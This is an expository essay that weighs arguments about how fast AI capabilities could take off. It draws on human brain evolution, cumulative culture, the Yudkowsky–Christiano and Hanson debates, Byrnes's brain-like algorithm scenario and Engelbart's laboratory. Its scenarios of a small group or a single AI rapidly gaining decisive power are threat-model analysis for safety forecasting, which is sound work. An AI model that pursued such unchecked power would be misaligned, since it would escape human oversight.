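Critics mostly dispute the assumptions that selection was steady and that brains, rather than culture, explain the difference in power. If selection wasn't steady, most of the relevant evolutionary search could have happened in the last 1% of the time, and the gain would no longer be surprising.

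Even if every step of the argument is right, we can't use it alone to work out how fast AI would take off. It compares the last part of a search with the whole, so we would also have to decide what corresponds to 1% of AI research. The field is about 70 years old, so 1% of its history is about eight months. But most of the researchers and nearly all of the computing power arrived recently, so 1% of the total effort could take much less time. Nobody has shown that either measure is the right one.

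### Returns on brain size

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, used the same history to try to work out more exactly how much ability a mind gains from more brain tissue, more computing power or better algorithms. An AI that improves itself will soon get stuck if these returns fall off steeply, but if they hold up, each improvement can help it make the next.

He began with the fact that the human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Natural selection should divide energy among the organs so that a little more would be about equally useful to each. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with only 19%. If extra thinking were of little use, the brain should then shrink and leave the saved energy to other organs, just as a household with enough light spends less on electricity after buying efficient bulbs. But our ancestors' brains grew to roughly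 four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Better algorithms must therefore have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, and there must have been something useful to do with the extra thought.

Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, in which people use more of something in total after it becomes more efficient. The pattern also suggests a feedback loop, since a better algorithm makes a larger brain more valuable and a larger brain benefits more from the next improvement in its algorithms.

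A factor of four is also small. Yudkowsky used human evolution to argue against the view that each step up in intelligence will require exponentially more computing power, which would slow any takeoff. He said that the path from *Australopithecus*, an upright ape with a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's, to *Homo sapiens* did not require a hundredfold increase in brain size. He attributed most of the gain to better algorithms. Evolution can change the size of an organ quickly, he argued, so if a larger brain had been enough, humans would probably have appeared much sooner.

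Yudkowsky's second line of evidence was timing. By his rough dates, it took 3.2 million years to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus* and another 1.8 million to get to *Homo sapiens*. If improvements had been getting ten times harder, the later stage should have taken far longer. This is difficult to test because nobody can measure intelligence directly from fossils, and someone could choose other fossils as milestones. He acknowledged the difficulty but thought that brain sizes, tools and campfires showed steady or slightly accelerating progress.

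Yudkowsky supported this with the mathematics of selection. A mutation that increases its carriers' reproduction by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. With a 3% advantage and 500,000 individuals, this comes to 875 generations, or around 22,000 years. With a 0.3% advantage, it takes ten times as long, and the mutation's chance of spreading falls from about 6% to 0.6%. If useful mutations kept occurring at the same rate but each brought a tenth of the benefit, a tenth as many would spread and each would add a tenth as much, so progress would be about a hundred times slower. He argued that human brains evolved too quickly for the benefits of individual mutations to have fallen like that.

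The argument is reasonable, but the formula measures reproductive success. If people compete mainly with other people, being slightly cleverer than a rival can greatly increase that success even when it adds little to what anyone can build. Yudkowsky conceded this for sexual selection, where many might want to mate with whoever seemed even slightly smarter. An AI working on a hard scientific problem gets no such advantage from being slightly smarter than its rivals.

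He also accepted that selection on brains almost certainly grew stronger during human evolution, perhaps by a lot. The more people did with their brains, the more their success depended on brains rather than, say, strength. He therefore no longer claimed that improvements had become easier as brains became more sophisticated. He concluded only that the record makes steeply falling returns unlikely. This claim is considerably weaker than the hominid variation argument, in which a little extra search brings a huge gain.

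More recent evolution fits Yudkowsky's argument less well. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as ours, so our ancestors were probably not under strong pressure to evolve larger ones. Part of the reason may be that a baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Yudkowsky doubted that this was a hard limit, because some people have unusually large heads and their mothers survived the birth. He thought it plausible that the benefits of larger brains, or of extra intelligence, had leveled off.

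The step from something like a chimpanzee to a human was probably about as easy as it looks, even if evolving chimpanzees took a lot of luck. A nearly impossible step could look easy to us, because only planets where intelligence evolved have anyone to study its history. But in Carter's hard-steps model, such steps should be spread over billions of years. Yudkowsky therefore argued that the few million years from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* are too short to contain one.

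### A scaled-up primate brain

Biologists can check part of this argument by counting neurons, the cells that carry signals in the brain. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues dissolve brain tissue into a uniform soup of cell nuclei, stain the nuclei that came from neurons and count a sample. In 2009 they reported an average of 86 billion neurons in the brains of four men.

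| Species | Brain weight | Neurons in the whole brain | Neurons in the cerebral cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | about 28 billion | about 6–7 billion |
| Human | 1.5 kg | 86 billion | 16 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |

The chimpanzee's total is an estimate based on its brain size and the pattern in other primates. In primates, the number of neurons rises roughly in proportion to the brain's weight, and a typical primate with a brain as heavy as ours would have about 93 billion. Rodent species with larger brains also have larger neurons, so a rodent brain of 1.5 kilograms would have only about 12 billion. Herculano-Houzel concluded that the human brain has an ordinary number of cells for a primate brain of its size.

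Brain anatomy supports the claim that the biological change was small. Humans have about three times as many neurons as chimpanzees, but their brains have the same basic layout. Yudkowsky argued that if evolution had spent millions of years remaking the brain, one might expect several new organs in it, but our brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains with an especially large front part.

The number of neurons in a brain doesn't explain why humans are so powerful, however. An elephant has three times as many neurons as a human, though nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps control movement. Neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, may matter more, but researchers estimated in 2014 that long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, which makes up most of the cortex. That is more than twice as many as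 humans have. Pilot whales may be less powerful than humans because they have no hands and live in water, where they can't light fires. They may also be less intelligent than their neuron count suggests, which would mean that how neurons are wired matters more than how many there are.

The human case is not a reliable measure of what tripling an AI's size would do. A brain can have as many neurons as one would expect of a large primate and still connect them differently. Our ancestors acquired more neurons and better connections together, so nobody has found a way to separate the effects of the two.

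### Smooth growth and sudden results

Fossil skulls show when brains grew, since the space inside a skull is a good guide to the size of the brain it held. In 2018 Andrew Du and colleagues analyzed 94 measurements of this space from 13 species that lived between 3.2 million and 500,000 years ago. Of the several patterns they compared, a gradual increase fitted best. Between 64% and 88% of the increase took place within species, depending on how finely one divides the fossils into species. The rest came from larger-brained species appearing and smaller-brained ones dying out.

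Thomas Püschel and colleagues reached a similar result in 2024 using fossils that cover about seven million years. Unlike earlier researchers, they separated changes within species from differences between species while also allowing for body size. They found that brains grew relative to body size within individual species, and grew faster in more recent ones. They did not find that brains stayed the same size for long periods and then jumped whenever a new species appeared.

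Brains grew very slowly, roughly tripling in size over three million years, or about 120,000 generations. That is an average increase of less than a thousandth of 1% per generation. But Du's team suspected that periods of rapid selection had alternated with periods of little change, over intervals too short to show in the fossil record. Some mental ability could have doubled within 5,000 years without leaving a trace in that record, though even 5,000 years is far too long to count as a fast takeoff.

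Human achievements changed far more abruptly than human brains. Our ancestors made hand axes for more than a million years. Brains reached about their present size at least 300,000 years ago, but farming began only around 11,000 years ago and writing around 5,000. Skulls kept getting rounder until some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, so the brain's organization may still have been changing, but the rounding ended long before farming began.

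A gradual change can have a sudden effect, so Yudkowsky and his critics could both accept everything in the fossil record. Yudkowsky liked the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up in Chicago in 1942. Its behavior depended on k, the average number of atoms split by the neutrons from one splitting atom. When k is slightly below one, such as 0.9994, the radiation rises to some level and stays there. Fermi's team pulled out a control rod little by little until k reached 1.0006, and the radiation then doubled every two minutes. When they shut the reactor down 28 minutes later, the radiation had increased about 16,000-fold.

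Gradually growing brains could have carried our ancestors over a threshold of this kind. For instance, a group might have begun to pass on slightly more knowledge than it lost in each generation. That would explain why the results came late and then kept accelerating. But the jump would then have depended on how groups accumulate knowledge, and the difference between an individual chimpanzee's brain and a human's would be only part of the cause. It would still be true that small biological changes brought great power, but this would tell us little about what a single, slightly smarter AI could do alone.

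### An undiscovered learning algorithm

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how brains learn, treats the human brain as proof that a certain kind of algorithm exists. His argument doesn't depend on a trend in brain size.

The human cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, each with around six layers of cells. Byrnes believes all of it runs more or less the same learning algorithm, which starts out knowing nothing. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after the split from chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to life on the African savanna. He concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered yet.

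In his view, large language models (LLMs), the systems behind most current AI, lack this core. They become useful early because they imitate an enormous amount of human writing. A brain-like system would have to work out most things for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go by playing against itself. It would look unimpressive for a long time. But he thinks any obstacle that could keep it from becoming superhuman would also keep it from becoming useful. Once those obstacles were gone, it would need little further work.

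Byrnes expects that a single gaming graphics chip could train and run an AI of human ability. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything, might take up to 30 person-years of research. In calendar time, he expects this to take anywhere from almost no time to two years, and a single training run of a few weeks might be enough. The takeoff would be local, because a small group could carry it out before anyone else took much notice. He argues that it also wouldn't depend on recursive self-improvement, because by the time such an AI could do excellent AI research, it would already be superhuman at most other things.

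Byrnes has to explain why nobody has found an algorithm this valuable. He argues that simple ideas can remain hidden for a long time, just as many mathematical proofs took great effort to find but look elegant afterwards. One of his examples was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers that nobody had proved when he wrote, despite a $1 million prize. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. This casts some doubt on his prediction that LLMs would remain research aids in the same class as search engines. If current AI finds the brain's algorithm, the new kind of system will arrive in a world that AI has already changed a great deal. Byrnes had already written that this would hardly matter to him, because the dangerous period begins after the discovery.

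In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, argued that someone would run an inefficient version in a huge data center more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He thought they would probably combine it with LLMs to get useful results sooner. A simple core doesn't guarantee quick development either. He thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, but they still took many years to reach their present abilities.

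Greenblatt also questioned the comparison with Go. He estimated that an AlphaZero-like system needs 30 to 300 times as much computing power to get from the level of a skilled amateur to far beyond the best human. Go programs as a whole took many years to cover that range. He gave about a 3% chance to the strict form of Byrnes's scenario, in which a small team with modest hardware gets from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gave about a 10% chance to a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress before AI can fully automate AI research.

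Other commenters doubted that the cortex uses a special algorithm. Several designs quite unlike the standard LLM perform about as well, which suggests that the choice of algorithm matters less than the amount of data and computing power. Someone replied that these designs might all share a limitation that the brain doesn't have.

The objection most relevant to human evolution is that natural selection keeps a change only if it helps right away. If the brain's algorithm has twenty important parts, most of them must have been useful before the rest existed, so AI researchers who rediscovered the parts one at a time should see twenty moderate gains. One commenter answered that engineers who copy a finished steam engine piece by piece may not get it to run until they add the last piece, even though its inventors improved it gradually.

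Byrnes replied that a half-finished system could get steadily better, but hardly anyone would care while LLMs did the same tasks more cheaply. The jump he predicts is therefore partly a jump in what people notice. It would be smaller if researchers could add the first few parts of the brain's method to an LLM and see the benefit at once. He doubts they can, because he thinks LLM developers already use every part that would help them, except the cortex's own algorithm.

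## Selection pressure and culture as other explanations of the human leap

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano disputes the hominid variation argument's assumption that selection for intelligence was steady. He thinks evolution only recently began to favor the abilities that make humans powerful, and that these abilities then improved quickly. He expects no similar change of direction in AI, because developers want AI to be useful from the start. Ngo (2020) named this the changing selection pressures argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*.

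Other critics attribute most of the human leap to culture, the knowledge and habits that people learn from one another. Culture can make a group far more powerful while its members' brains stay the same. Both critics and proponents of fast takeoff cite this to support their forecasts.

### A change in what selection favors

A chimpanzee has more surviving young if it finds food, avoids leopards and handles its rivals well, but skill at science or engineering would hardly help. Christiano argued that we therefore shouldn't be surprised if a few simple changes would make chimpanzees much better at science or engineering. Natural selection could miss such changes for millions of years, because it doesn't favor a skill for the help it would give distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on their knowledge even when their group gains a great deal.

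An invented example shows how steady selection can look like a jump. An ape has two abilities, foraging and teaching. Selection adds one point of ability every 100,000 years, split according to how much each ability affects the number of surviving young. For six million years teaching hardly matters and gets 2% of each point, so the ape ends up with 58.8 points of foraging and 1.2 of teaching. Then the climate changes, and the young starve unless they learn to use difficult tools. Teaching now gets 80% of each point and rises from 1.2 points to 9.2 within a million years.

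Someone who measured only teaching would see its growth rate rise 40-fold, even though selection worked equally fast throughout. At the earlier rate, the last eight points would have taken 40 million years. A breeder who had put 80% of each point into teaching from the beginning would have reached 9.2 points in 1.15 million years, and halfway through would have had an ape that taught half as well as the final one.

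Christiano thinks AI developers resemble breeders because they keep what makes a system useful. Usefulness should therefore rise fairly steadily, and an AI only as intelligent as a chimpanzee should already be very valuable because its developers will have directed that intelligence toward useful work. Abilities that nobody is trying to improve may still jump.

He added that the gap between chimpanzees and humans looks nothing like the normal course of technology. This may be because intelligence is unlike other technologies, or because evolution was selecting for something different from what engineers work toward. The more plausible the second explanation seems, the less evidence the gap provides about intelligence.

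A weakness of the invented example is that it treats every point of teaching as equally hard to gain and equally useful. If teaching were useless below five points, or if one small change could add eight points at once, even the breeder would see a jump.

### Would developers miss what evolution missed?

Ngo, an AI researcher, asked whether simple changes could have made apes much better at accumulating culture, and whether developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. Christiano's argument holds only if both answers are yes. Ngo put the chance of a yes at 50% for the first question and 30% for the second. A reader pointed out that, if the two are independent, the argument has an 85% chance of failing. Ngo moved only slightly toward expecting a very fast takeoff, because he became less sure with each step that he was analyzing the right thing.

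Ngo's explanations of why apes lack advanced culture lead to different forecasts. He gave a 45% probability to the one that fits Christiano's view, that selection didn't directly favor cultural skills. Language is no use to a lone speaker, and listeners have to worry about lies. But altruism faces similar obstacles, and chimpanzees are sometimes altruistic, so Ngo found it odd that the beginnings of culture wouldn't have emerged if they were even more useful than altruism.

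He gave 40% to the possibility that culture isn't worth much until a species is already good at other things. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill lasts for an average of 1/(1 − p) attempts, counting the one that fails. That is 10 attempts at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable. The number of skills a group has might still grow gradually, because some skills are easier to copy than others and might become reliable one after another.

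The remaining 15% went to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex to evolve without human-like general intelligence. Here too, an important ability could arrive quickly once its prerequisites were in place, even if developers had been aiming for it all along.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that Ngo was wrong to treat the matter as an oversight by evolution. In his analogy, someone who has studied physics for years may learn abstract algebra very quickly when a physics problem calls for it. A graph of their skill at algebra would show a jump, but only because they had been learning something else. Shah would expect smooth progress even from developers who optimized as badly as evolution, provided they judged their systems by usefulness. The two also discussed a hypothetical in which monkeys are bred for progress toward a technological civilization.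 Shah expected this to go much more smoothly than human evolution did, while Ngo leaned slightly the other way.

Ngo noted that AI researchers dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a 1969 book about the networks' limits. He also argued that AI differs from most technologies because an automatic training process does most of the detailed design. Researchers don't understand the result well, so they may overlook an important idea. They may also be unable to specify the ability they want, and have to train on whatever they can measure and hope that it generalizes. In that case, their training process could miss things for much the same reasons evolution did.

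Growing computing power could make the effect of a late discovery more abrupt. If ideas and computing power can replace each other, steady growth in computing power smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas. If each makes the other more valuable, an idea that researchers overlook for ten years will have a far larger effect when they find it. Ngo guessed that AI was moving toward the second case. He acknowledged that progress might still be smooth because people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so even a system with uneven abilities can be useful, whereas an animal has to do everything for itself to survive.

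### Almost the same technology, almost none of the effect

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated this online. Yudkowsky accepted that a breakthrough nearly always has precursors, but denied that they have nearly the same effect. An hour before Fermi's reactor started up, there was a pile that was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but these weren't aircraft that flew 80% slower. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of humans' "brain tech" but less than 10% of humans' impact on their environment.

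He had already conceded in 2013 that selection on brains grew stronger during human evolution, but he objected that selection never favored nuclear engineering in humans either. It favored chipping hand axes, carrying water and outwitting other humans, and the resulting brains were general enough for physics and metallurgy. He argued that some fairly small additions to an ape's mind must open up many fields at once, since natural selection can't have added many genes in the time available.

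This is a good reply to the two-ability example. That example explains why teaching improved late, but not why an ape bred to teach should be able to build a reactor. The reply is less effective against the cultural explanation, because no early human could build a reactor. People first needed knowledge accumulated over thousands of generations, and Yudkowsky himself said that humans had added new ways of thinking that required no change to the brain.

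Yudkowsky also accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance, by showing that evolution and AI research differ and then assuming that AI research would follow a smooth curve. He wanted Christiano to work out what curve the human record implies and how deliberate selection for usefulness would change it. He agreed that the curve should look at least somewhat different, and thought it very plausible that AI would first become general while still weaker than a human. But he doubted that AI would then have four years to double the world economy before anyone found something more powerful.

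Christiano answered that thresholds produce surprises mainly when few people are working near them. If some system could take off in a day, years earlier there was probably one that could have done it in a month, and that one would have taken off first. He compared this to cultural change, which one would expect to overtake biological evolution when it became equally fast, not only once it was infinitely faster. In another of their 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky said that at a sufficiently high level things take off "humans-from-hominids style". Christiano replied that one can measure how long an AI takes to do a task and how good its output is, and that both improve gradually.

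They came closest to the root of the disagreement that November, when Yudkowsky imagined someone investing in fast animals before the invention of farming. This investor would try to improve cheetahs by copying falcons and would ignore humans. But humans couldn't outrun a cheetah until they built machines to do it, and by then they had already taken over. Similarly, investors could fund profitable kinds of AI while the kind that eventually takes off looked unimpressive.

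Christiano replied that he cared more about when an AI starts helping people design robots, and especially AI, than about when it becomes the better robot. Evolution has no equivalent, because early humans did not help natural selection design better animals. An AI that could do even mediocre AI research would be extremely valuable, so investors would notice it well before anyone built a great one. In the September debate he had also predicted that poor coding assistants would be followed by slightly better ones, and that they would have a real effect on programming long before any takeoff. Coding assistants have since become useful in stages, which supports his prediction so far, though a different kind of system could still behave as Yudkowsky fears.

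### How a group gains power without better brains

In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills died of hunger and disease beside Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people had lived for thousands of years. The two men had been eating nardoo, a local fern, but probably didn't know how to prepare it to destroy an enzyme that breaks down vitamin B1. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses this story to argue that humans owe their success less to individual cleverness than to cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what it learned from the last until people know far more than anyone could have worked out alone.

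A simple calculation shows how this can produce a sudden change. Suppose a group has K units of knowledge. Each generation passes on a fraction f of it, makes g new discoveries for every unit it already has, and makes c discoveries from scratch. The next generation then has

(f + g)K + c

Knowledge levels off at c/(1 − f − g) as long as f + g is below one. If c is 5 and g is zero, knowledge stops at 50 units when f is 0.90 and at 100 when f is 0.95. With f still at 0.95, raising g to 0.03 lifts the ceiling to 250. Raising g to 0.06 brings f + g to 1.01, so there is no ceiling, and knowledge eventually grows by about 1% per generation, doubling roughly every 1,700 years.

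Once the sum exceeds one, growth continues without any further change in brains. Better brains might have raised f or g initially, but so might larger groups, longer childhoods or more contact between neighbors. A group's sum can also fall back below one. Henrich argued that this happened in Tasmania after rising seas cut it off from Australia around 12,000 years ago. Its few thousand people stopped making bone tools and catching fish, in his view because too few experts were left to copy. Other researchers think the Tasmanians had found better ways to get food.

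Culture may also have changed brains. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli, Henrich et al., 2018) uses a mathematical model and computer simulation to study how brains and culture evolve together. The simulated individuals inherit a brain size and a tendency to learn either alone or from others. A larger brain makes early death more likely, but it can hold more knowledge, which improves survival. Groups with more knowledge can support more members, so the next generation has more people to learn from.

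Brain size and knowledge settle at a stable level under most conditions, but in a narrow range of conditions they keep increasing each other, because a growing stock of knowledge favors brains that can hold more of it. This requires accurate copying, ancestors who were already fairly good at learning alone, and an environment in which knowledge is useful. It also helps if a few individuals don't monopolize reproduction. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* points out that almost any skills can drive the process if they are mentally demanding, need accurate copying and help people reproduce.

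A model like this can only show that the process is possible, since nobody knows the true values for our ancestors. But it suggests how the cultural explanation and Christiano's could both be right. As culture gave our ancestors more to learn, selection favored good learners more strongly, so culture itself may have changed the selection pressure.

### Culture as a reason to expect a slower takeoff

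Hanson said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) that, according to the research on human uniqueness, language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain rather than a clear difference in its architecture. This fits his broader view that innovation mostly consists of many small steps. He said evidence of important architectural differences between human and other primate brains could change his mind about intelligence.

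The essayist Vinding (2020) argues in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that the leap happened mostly between early and modern humans, through culture. *Chimpanzee material culture* describes the technological gap between chimpanzees and human foragers as "surprisingly narrow", at least for getting food. If early humans with brains much like ours were only modestly more powerful than apes, a comparable improvement in a single machine might not achieve much on its own.

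Vinding also argues that the leap can't happen again. Humans went from having no symbolic language to having one, and from having no technology that builds on earlier technology to having a great deal of it. An AI could improve our physics, but nobody can again go from no physics to physics. This argument is a fair objection to the idea that AI will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to chimpanzees. It is weaker as a forecast of AI's power, because we might not recognize the next step from nothing to something in advance, just as an ape could not have described writing. An AI could also gain overwhelming power from purely quantitative improvements.

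Vinding's other argument is that human abilities span a wide range, so AI may take a long time to pass through it. Computers took more than four decades to get from beating chess novices to beating the world champion, with about a million times more computing power by the end. He cites an estimate that perfect play would rate only about 700 points above the best human, while a beginner is about 2,500 points below. But perfect play is a ceiling in chess, and there may be much more room above humans in engineering or persuasion.

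Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes the most detailed case. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas. Pope starts from the fact that animals learn throughout their lives and lose nearly everything they have learned when they die. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion of them in a generation, while evolution makes one. If people pass on just one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture would still advance around 100,000 times as fast as genes.

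In his view, humans got around a bottleneck that had been wasting almost all of this learning, and that can happen only once. AI developers don't waste effort on that scale, because they put most of their computing power into one large training run instead of spreading it over millions of short-lived learners. They train each new model from scratch, but each uses much more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, perfect reuse of all earlier training would add only about 11% to the newest model's training.

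Pope still considers a fast takeoff possible, since AIs could speed up AI research or seek out new training data, for example by running their own biology experiments. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the rise of culture, because neither would suddenly release a process thousands of times faster than anything before it.

One critic replied that animals waste less of what they learn than Pope supposes. Parents teach their young by example, beavers leave dams behind, and about a tenth of the neurons in certain parts of a monkey's cortex respond both when it performs an action and when it sees another do the same. The critic thought it would be strange if so many species could pass on what they learn and none had made full use of this ability. Pope answered that a channel of fixed capacity gives every generation the same head start, while human culture carries more and more. In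 the calculation above, other animals have a sum below one. This matches the primatologist Howard-Spink's comment in Discover Wildlife's *Chimp video shows one of the most complex tool-use behaviours* that chimpanzees have probably used stone tools in much the same way for thousands of years.

Pope's answer is convincing about animals, but it reintroduces a threshold, and AI could have one of its own. When Pope wrote, a chatbot that learned something from a user generally lost it when the conversation ended. If developers let millions of copies pool what they learn in use, that would ease a similar bottleneck. The gain would depend on how much of that knowledge ordinary training already captures.

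### A library waiting for a reader

The cultural explanation can also support a fast takeoff, because AI could skip the slow accumulation of knowledge that humans needed. An early human with a modern brain had no one to learn physics from, since later generations had yet to discover it. A machine with the same ability could start with everything people have written down. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a machine's abilities might grow very quickly once it could read with real understanding, because it could then absorb whole libraries at electronic speed.

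Large language models have complicated this argument. Developers trained them on a large share of the world's public text while the models still understood it poorly, so successive models drew on the store of knowledge gradually. Yudkowsky said in 2021 that such systems learn mostly shallow patterns from their data. If he was right, a deeper learner could still gain much from that store, perhaps one built on the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects. But even that learner would gain less of an advantage over its rivals than over an ape, since the rivals could learn from the same text.

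### What would separate the explanations

Breeding experiments could test how much it matters which trait is selected. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness alone. In 2005 Brian Hare and colleagues reported that cubs from this line followed human pointing as well as puppies did, so a few decades of selection had brought out a social skill that wild foxes hardly show. This supports Christiano's view that simple changes can go unused for a long time, but also Yudkowsky's view that selection for one ability can produce another as a by-product. A better test would be to select directly for learning from others over many generations and see whether the skill improved steadily or suddenly.

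If culture explains most of the leap, technology should depend on population and contact even among people with the same brains. In 2010 Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found that among ten Pacific island societies, the larger ones had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Studies of hunter-gatherers elsewhere have often found no such link. Experiments with apes suggest that upbringing matters too. None of eleven chimpanzees in one experiment made sharp stone flakes on their own, but bonobos and an orangutan learned to after living closely with people and seeing it done.

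Psychologists have also tried to find out what human intelligence was selected for. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner* compares the cultural explanation with the idea that our ancestors became clever by outwitting each other, which is close to Yudkowsky's guess about politics. Children aged three to seven watched an interaction that they could either copy or exploit to win more stickers from a partner. They mostly kept copying, even when it sometimes earned them fewer stickers. This favors the cultural explanation, although small children may be too young to scheme well.

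Even if these experiments settle what happened to our ancestors, they can't show how AI will develop. On that question, Christiano said the most damaging evidence against his view would be a valuable AI application that came from a clever insight in a neglected area. Yudkowsky thought he had found something similar in November 2021, when a program called EfficientZero learned to play Atari games from about two hours of experience. The improvement turned out to be roughly fourfold over two years, which Yudkowsky conceded was an ordinary pace for software.

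## Engelbart's laboratory and who gains from an innovation

Hanson began his side of the 2008 debate by asking readers to imagine that they were investors reviewing a business plan from a firm called UberTool. The firm has found a set of tools that help improve one another. Tool A helps improve tool B, B helps improve C, and C helps improve A. UberTool plans to spend millions going around this loop as fast as it can. It will sell a few minor patents but keep its main improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries.

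Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working. In a post collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, he wrote that loops like this are common and contribute to ordinary growth. Occasionally one sets off a burst of mutual improvement, which usually runs out quickly. He counted at most three bursts in human history that had substantially changed the world economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky replied that UberTool would need something on the scale of the first animal brains or human brains. He would also distrust founders who talked about return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan wouldn't.

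The next day, Hanson named Douglas Engelbart as the person he thought had come closest to trying it. Engelbart was an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California and is now best known for inventing the computer mouse.

### A laboratory that built its own tools

Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, proposed to make people better at solving complex problems. He treated a trained person and their tools, language and working methods as a single system, and expected any improvement in one part to trigger a chain of improvements in the others. He planned to take the quickest gains first and use the added ability to pursue the next ones. He therefore recommended starting with a system to help computer programmers.

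Engelbart had high hopes for people working together through computers. In a fictional scene in his report, a user of such a system estimates that three people working this way are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without computers.

Engelbart called his method "bootstrapping". His staff did their daily work on the system they were building and improved it as they went. On 9 December 1968 they demonstrated it in San Francisco to about a thousand computer professionals, most of whom were seeing a mouse, linked documents and video conferencing for the first time. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) puts the team at about 30 people by 1969. The Computer History Museum gives a peak of 50.

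The laboratory was also the second site on the ARPANET, after the University of California, Los Angeles. Engelbart had volunteered in 1967 to run the network's information center, which collected and distributed the documents users needed, including the network's protocols, the rules by which computers exchange data. He hoped that people who came for the documents would stay to use his system, giving him a larger community to test the next round of tools on, but most other sites only wanted the documents.

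Several of the system's developers left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new research center in Palo Alto. In 1972 Engelbart divided the remaining staff into groups that had to meet for at least two hours a week to discuss the organization and their own development. Bardini and Friedewald suggest that the resulting crisis partly explains why the laboratory contributed less to the network's design that year. Hanson writes that Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. According to Silicon Valley Watcher's *Exclusive Interview with Seminal 1960s Computer Visionary Doug Engelbart*, the last of his money from SRI was gone by 1979, after unfavorable reviews from other researchers.

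### Thousands of small insights

Engelbart understood years before almost anyone else what computers could do for the people who build them, and he led a skilled team that worked on this. Yet his tools didn't make the team radically more productive, even at improving the tools. Hanson doubted that traveling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and the small ones usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

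The laboratory's electronic mail system, for example, could file every message permanently and link it to earlier ones, but it was designed for people logged on to the same computer. Elsewhere on the network, people wrote much simpler mail programs that could send messages between machines, and these became the standard.

Hanson has since described the issue as how "lumpy" innovation is, meaning how much of total progress comes from a few large advances. In his 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he said that the most cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations, and that this pattern is about the same in every academic field. He also mentioned a record of the best locomotives since about 1800, in which the largest jumps make up a small part of the total improvement. Citations are a rough guide because they show how often researchers refer to an idea, not how much it improved anything.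 But both examples fit his view that a big idea needs many small ones to make it work, which smooths out its effect.

Hanson challenged Yudkowsky to explain why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should succeed with a plan that looks hopeless for UberTool.

Engelbart's laboratory is a single case and an imperfect test. As Yudkowsky noted, Engelbart wasn't trying to take over the world with a small group. He showed his inventions to anyone who would look, and some of his best people left. A secretive and better managed firm might have done more with the same ideas. The case is more useful as a warning that an early, correct vision and a real loop of improvement don't guarantee even a modest lead.

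### How strong the loop has to be

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak. He proposed a factor called "recursivity", which is roughly how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work or changes its own structure. He thought recursivity largely explained why human brains took over and Engelbart did not.

Yudkowsky thought Engelbart had overestimated how much of thinking a computer can help with. Suppose Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20% more productive, but struggling with the typewriter is only a tenth as much of the work of writing as he believed. The real gain is then 2%. The hard part, coming up with good sentences and arguments, happens in the brain, and the mouse didn't change his engineers' brains. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a mouse that raised its user's IQ by one point with every click. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms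 would be more like that mouse, because it would be improving what does the inventing.

A simple model shows why the strength of the loop matters so much. Suppose each unit of improvement makes possible k further units, which in turn make possible k² more, and so on. The total is

1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)

as long as k is below one. At k = 0.5 the loop doubles the original gain, at 0.9 it multiplies it by 10, and at 0.99 by 100. At k = 1 each round adds as much as the last, so the total has no limit, and above one each round adds more than the one before. After 50 rounds, one unit has become about 10 units at k = 0.9, 51 at k = 1, and nearly 1,300 at k = 1.1. This is the same kind of threshold as in Fermi's reactor, from which Yudkowsky borrowed the letter.

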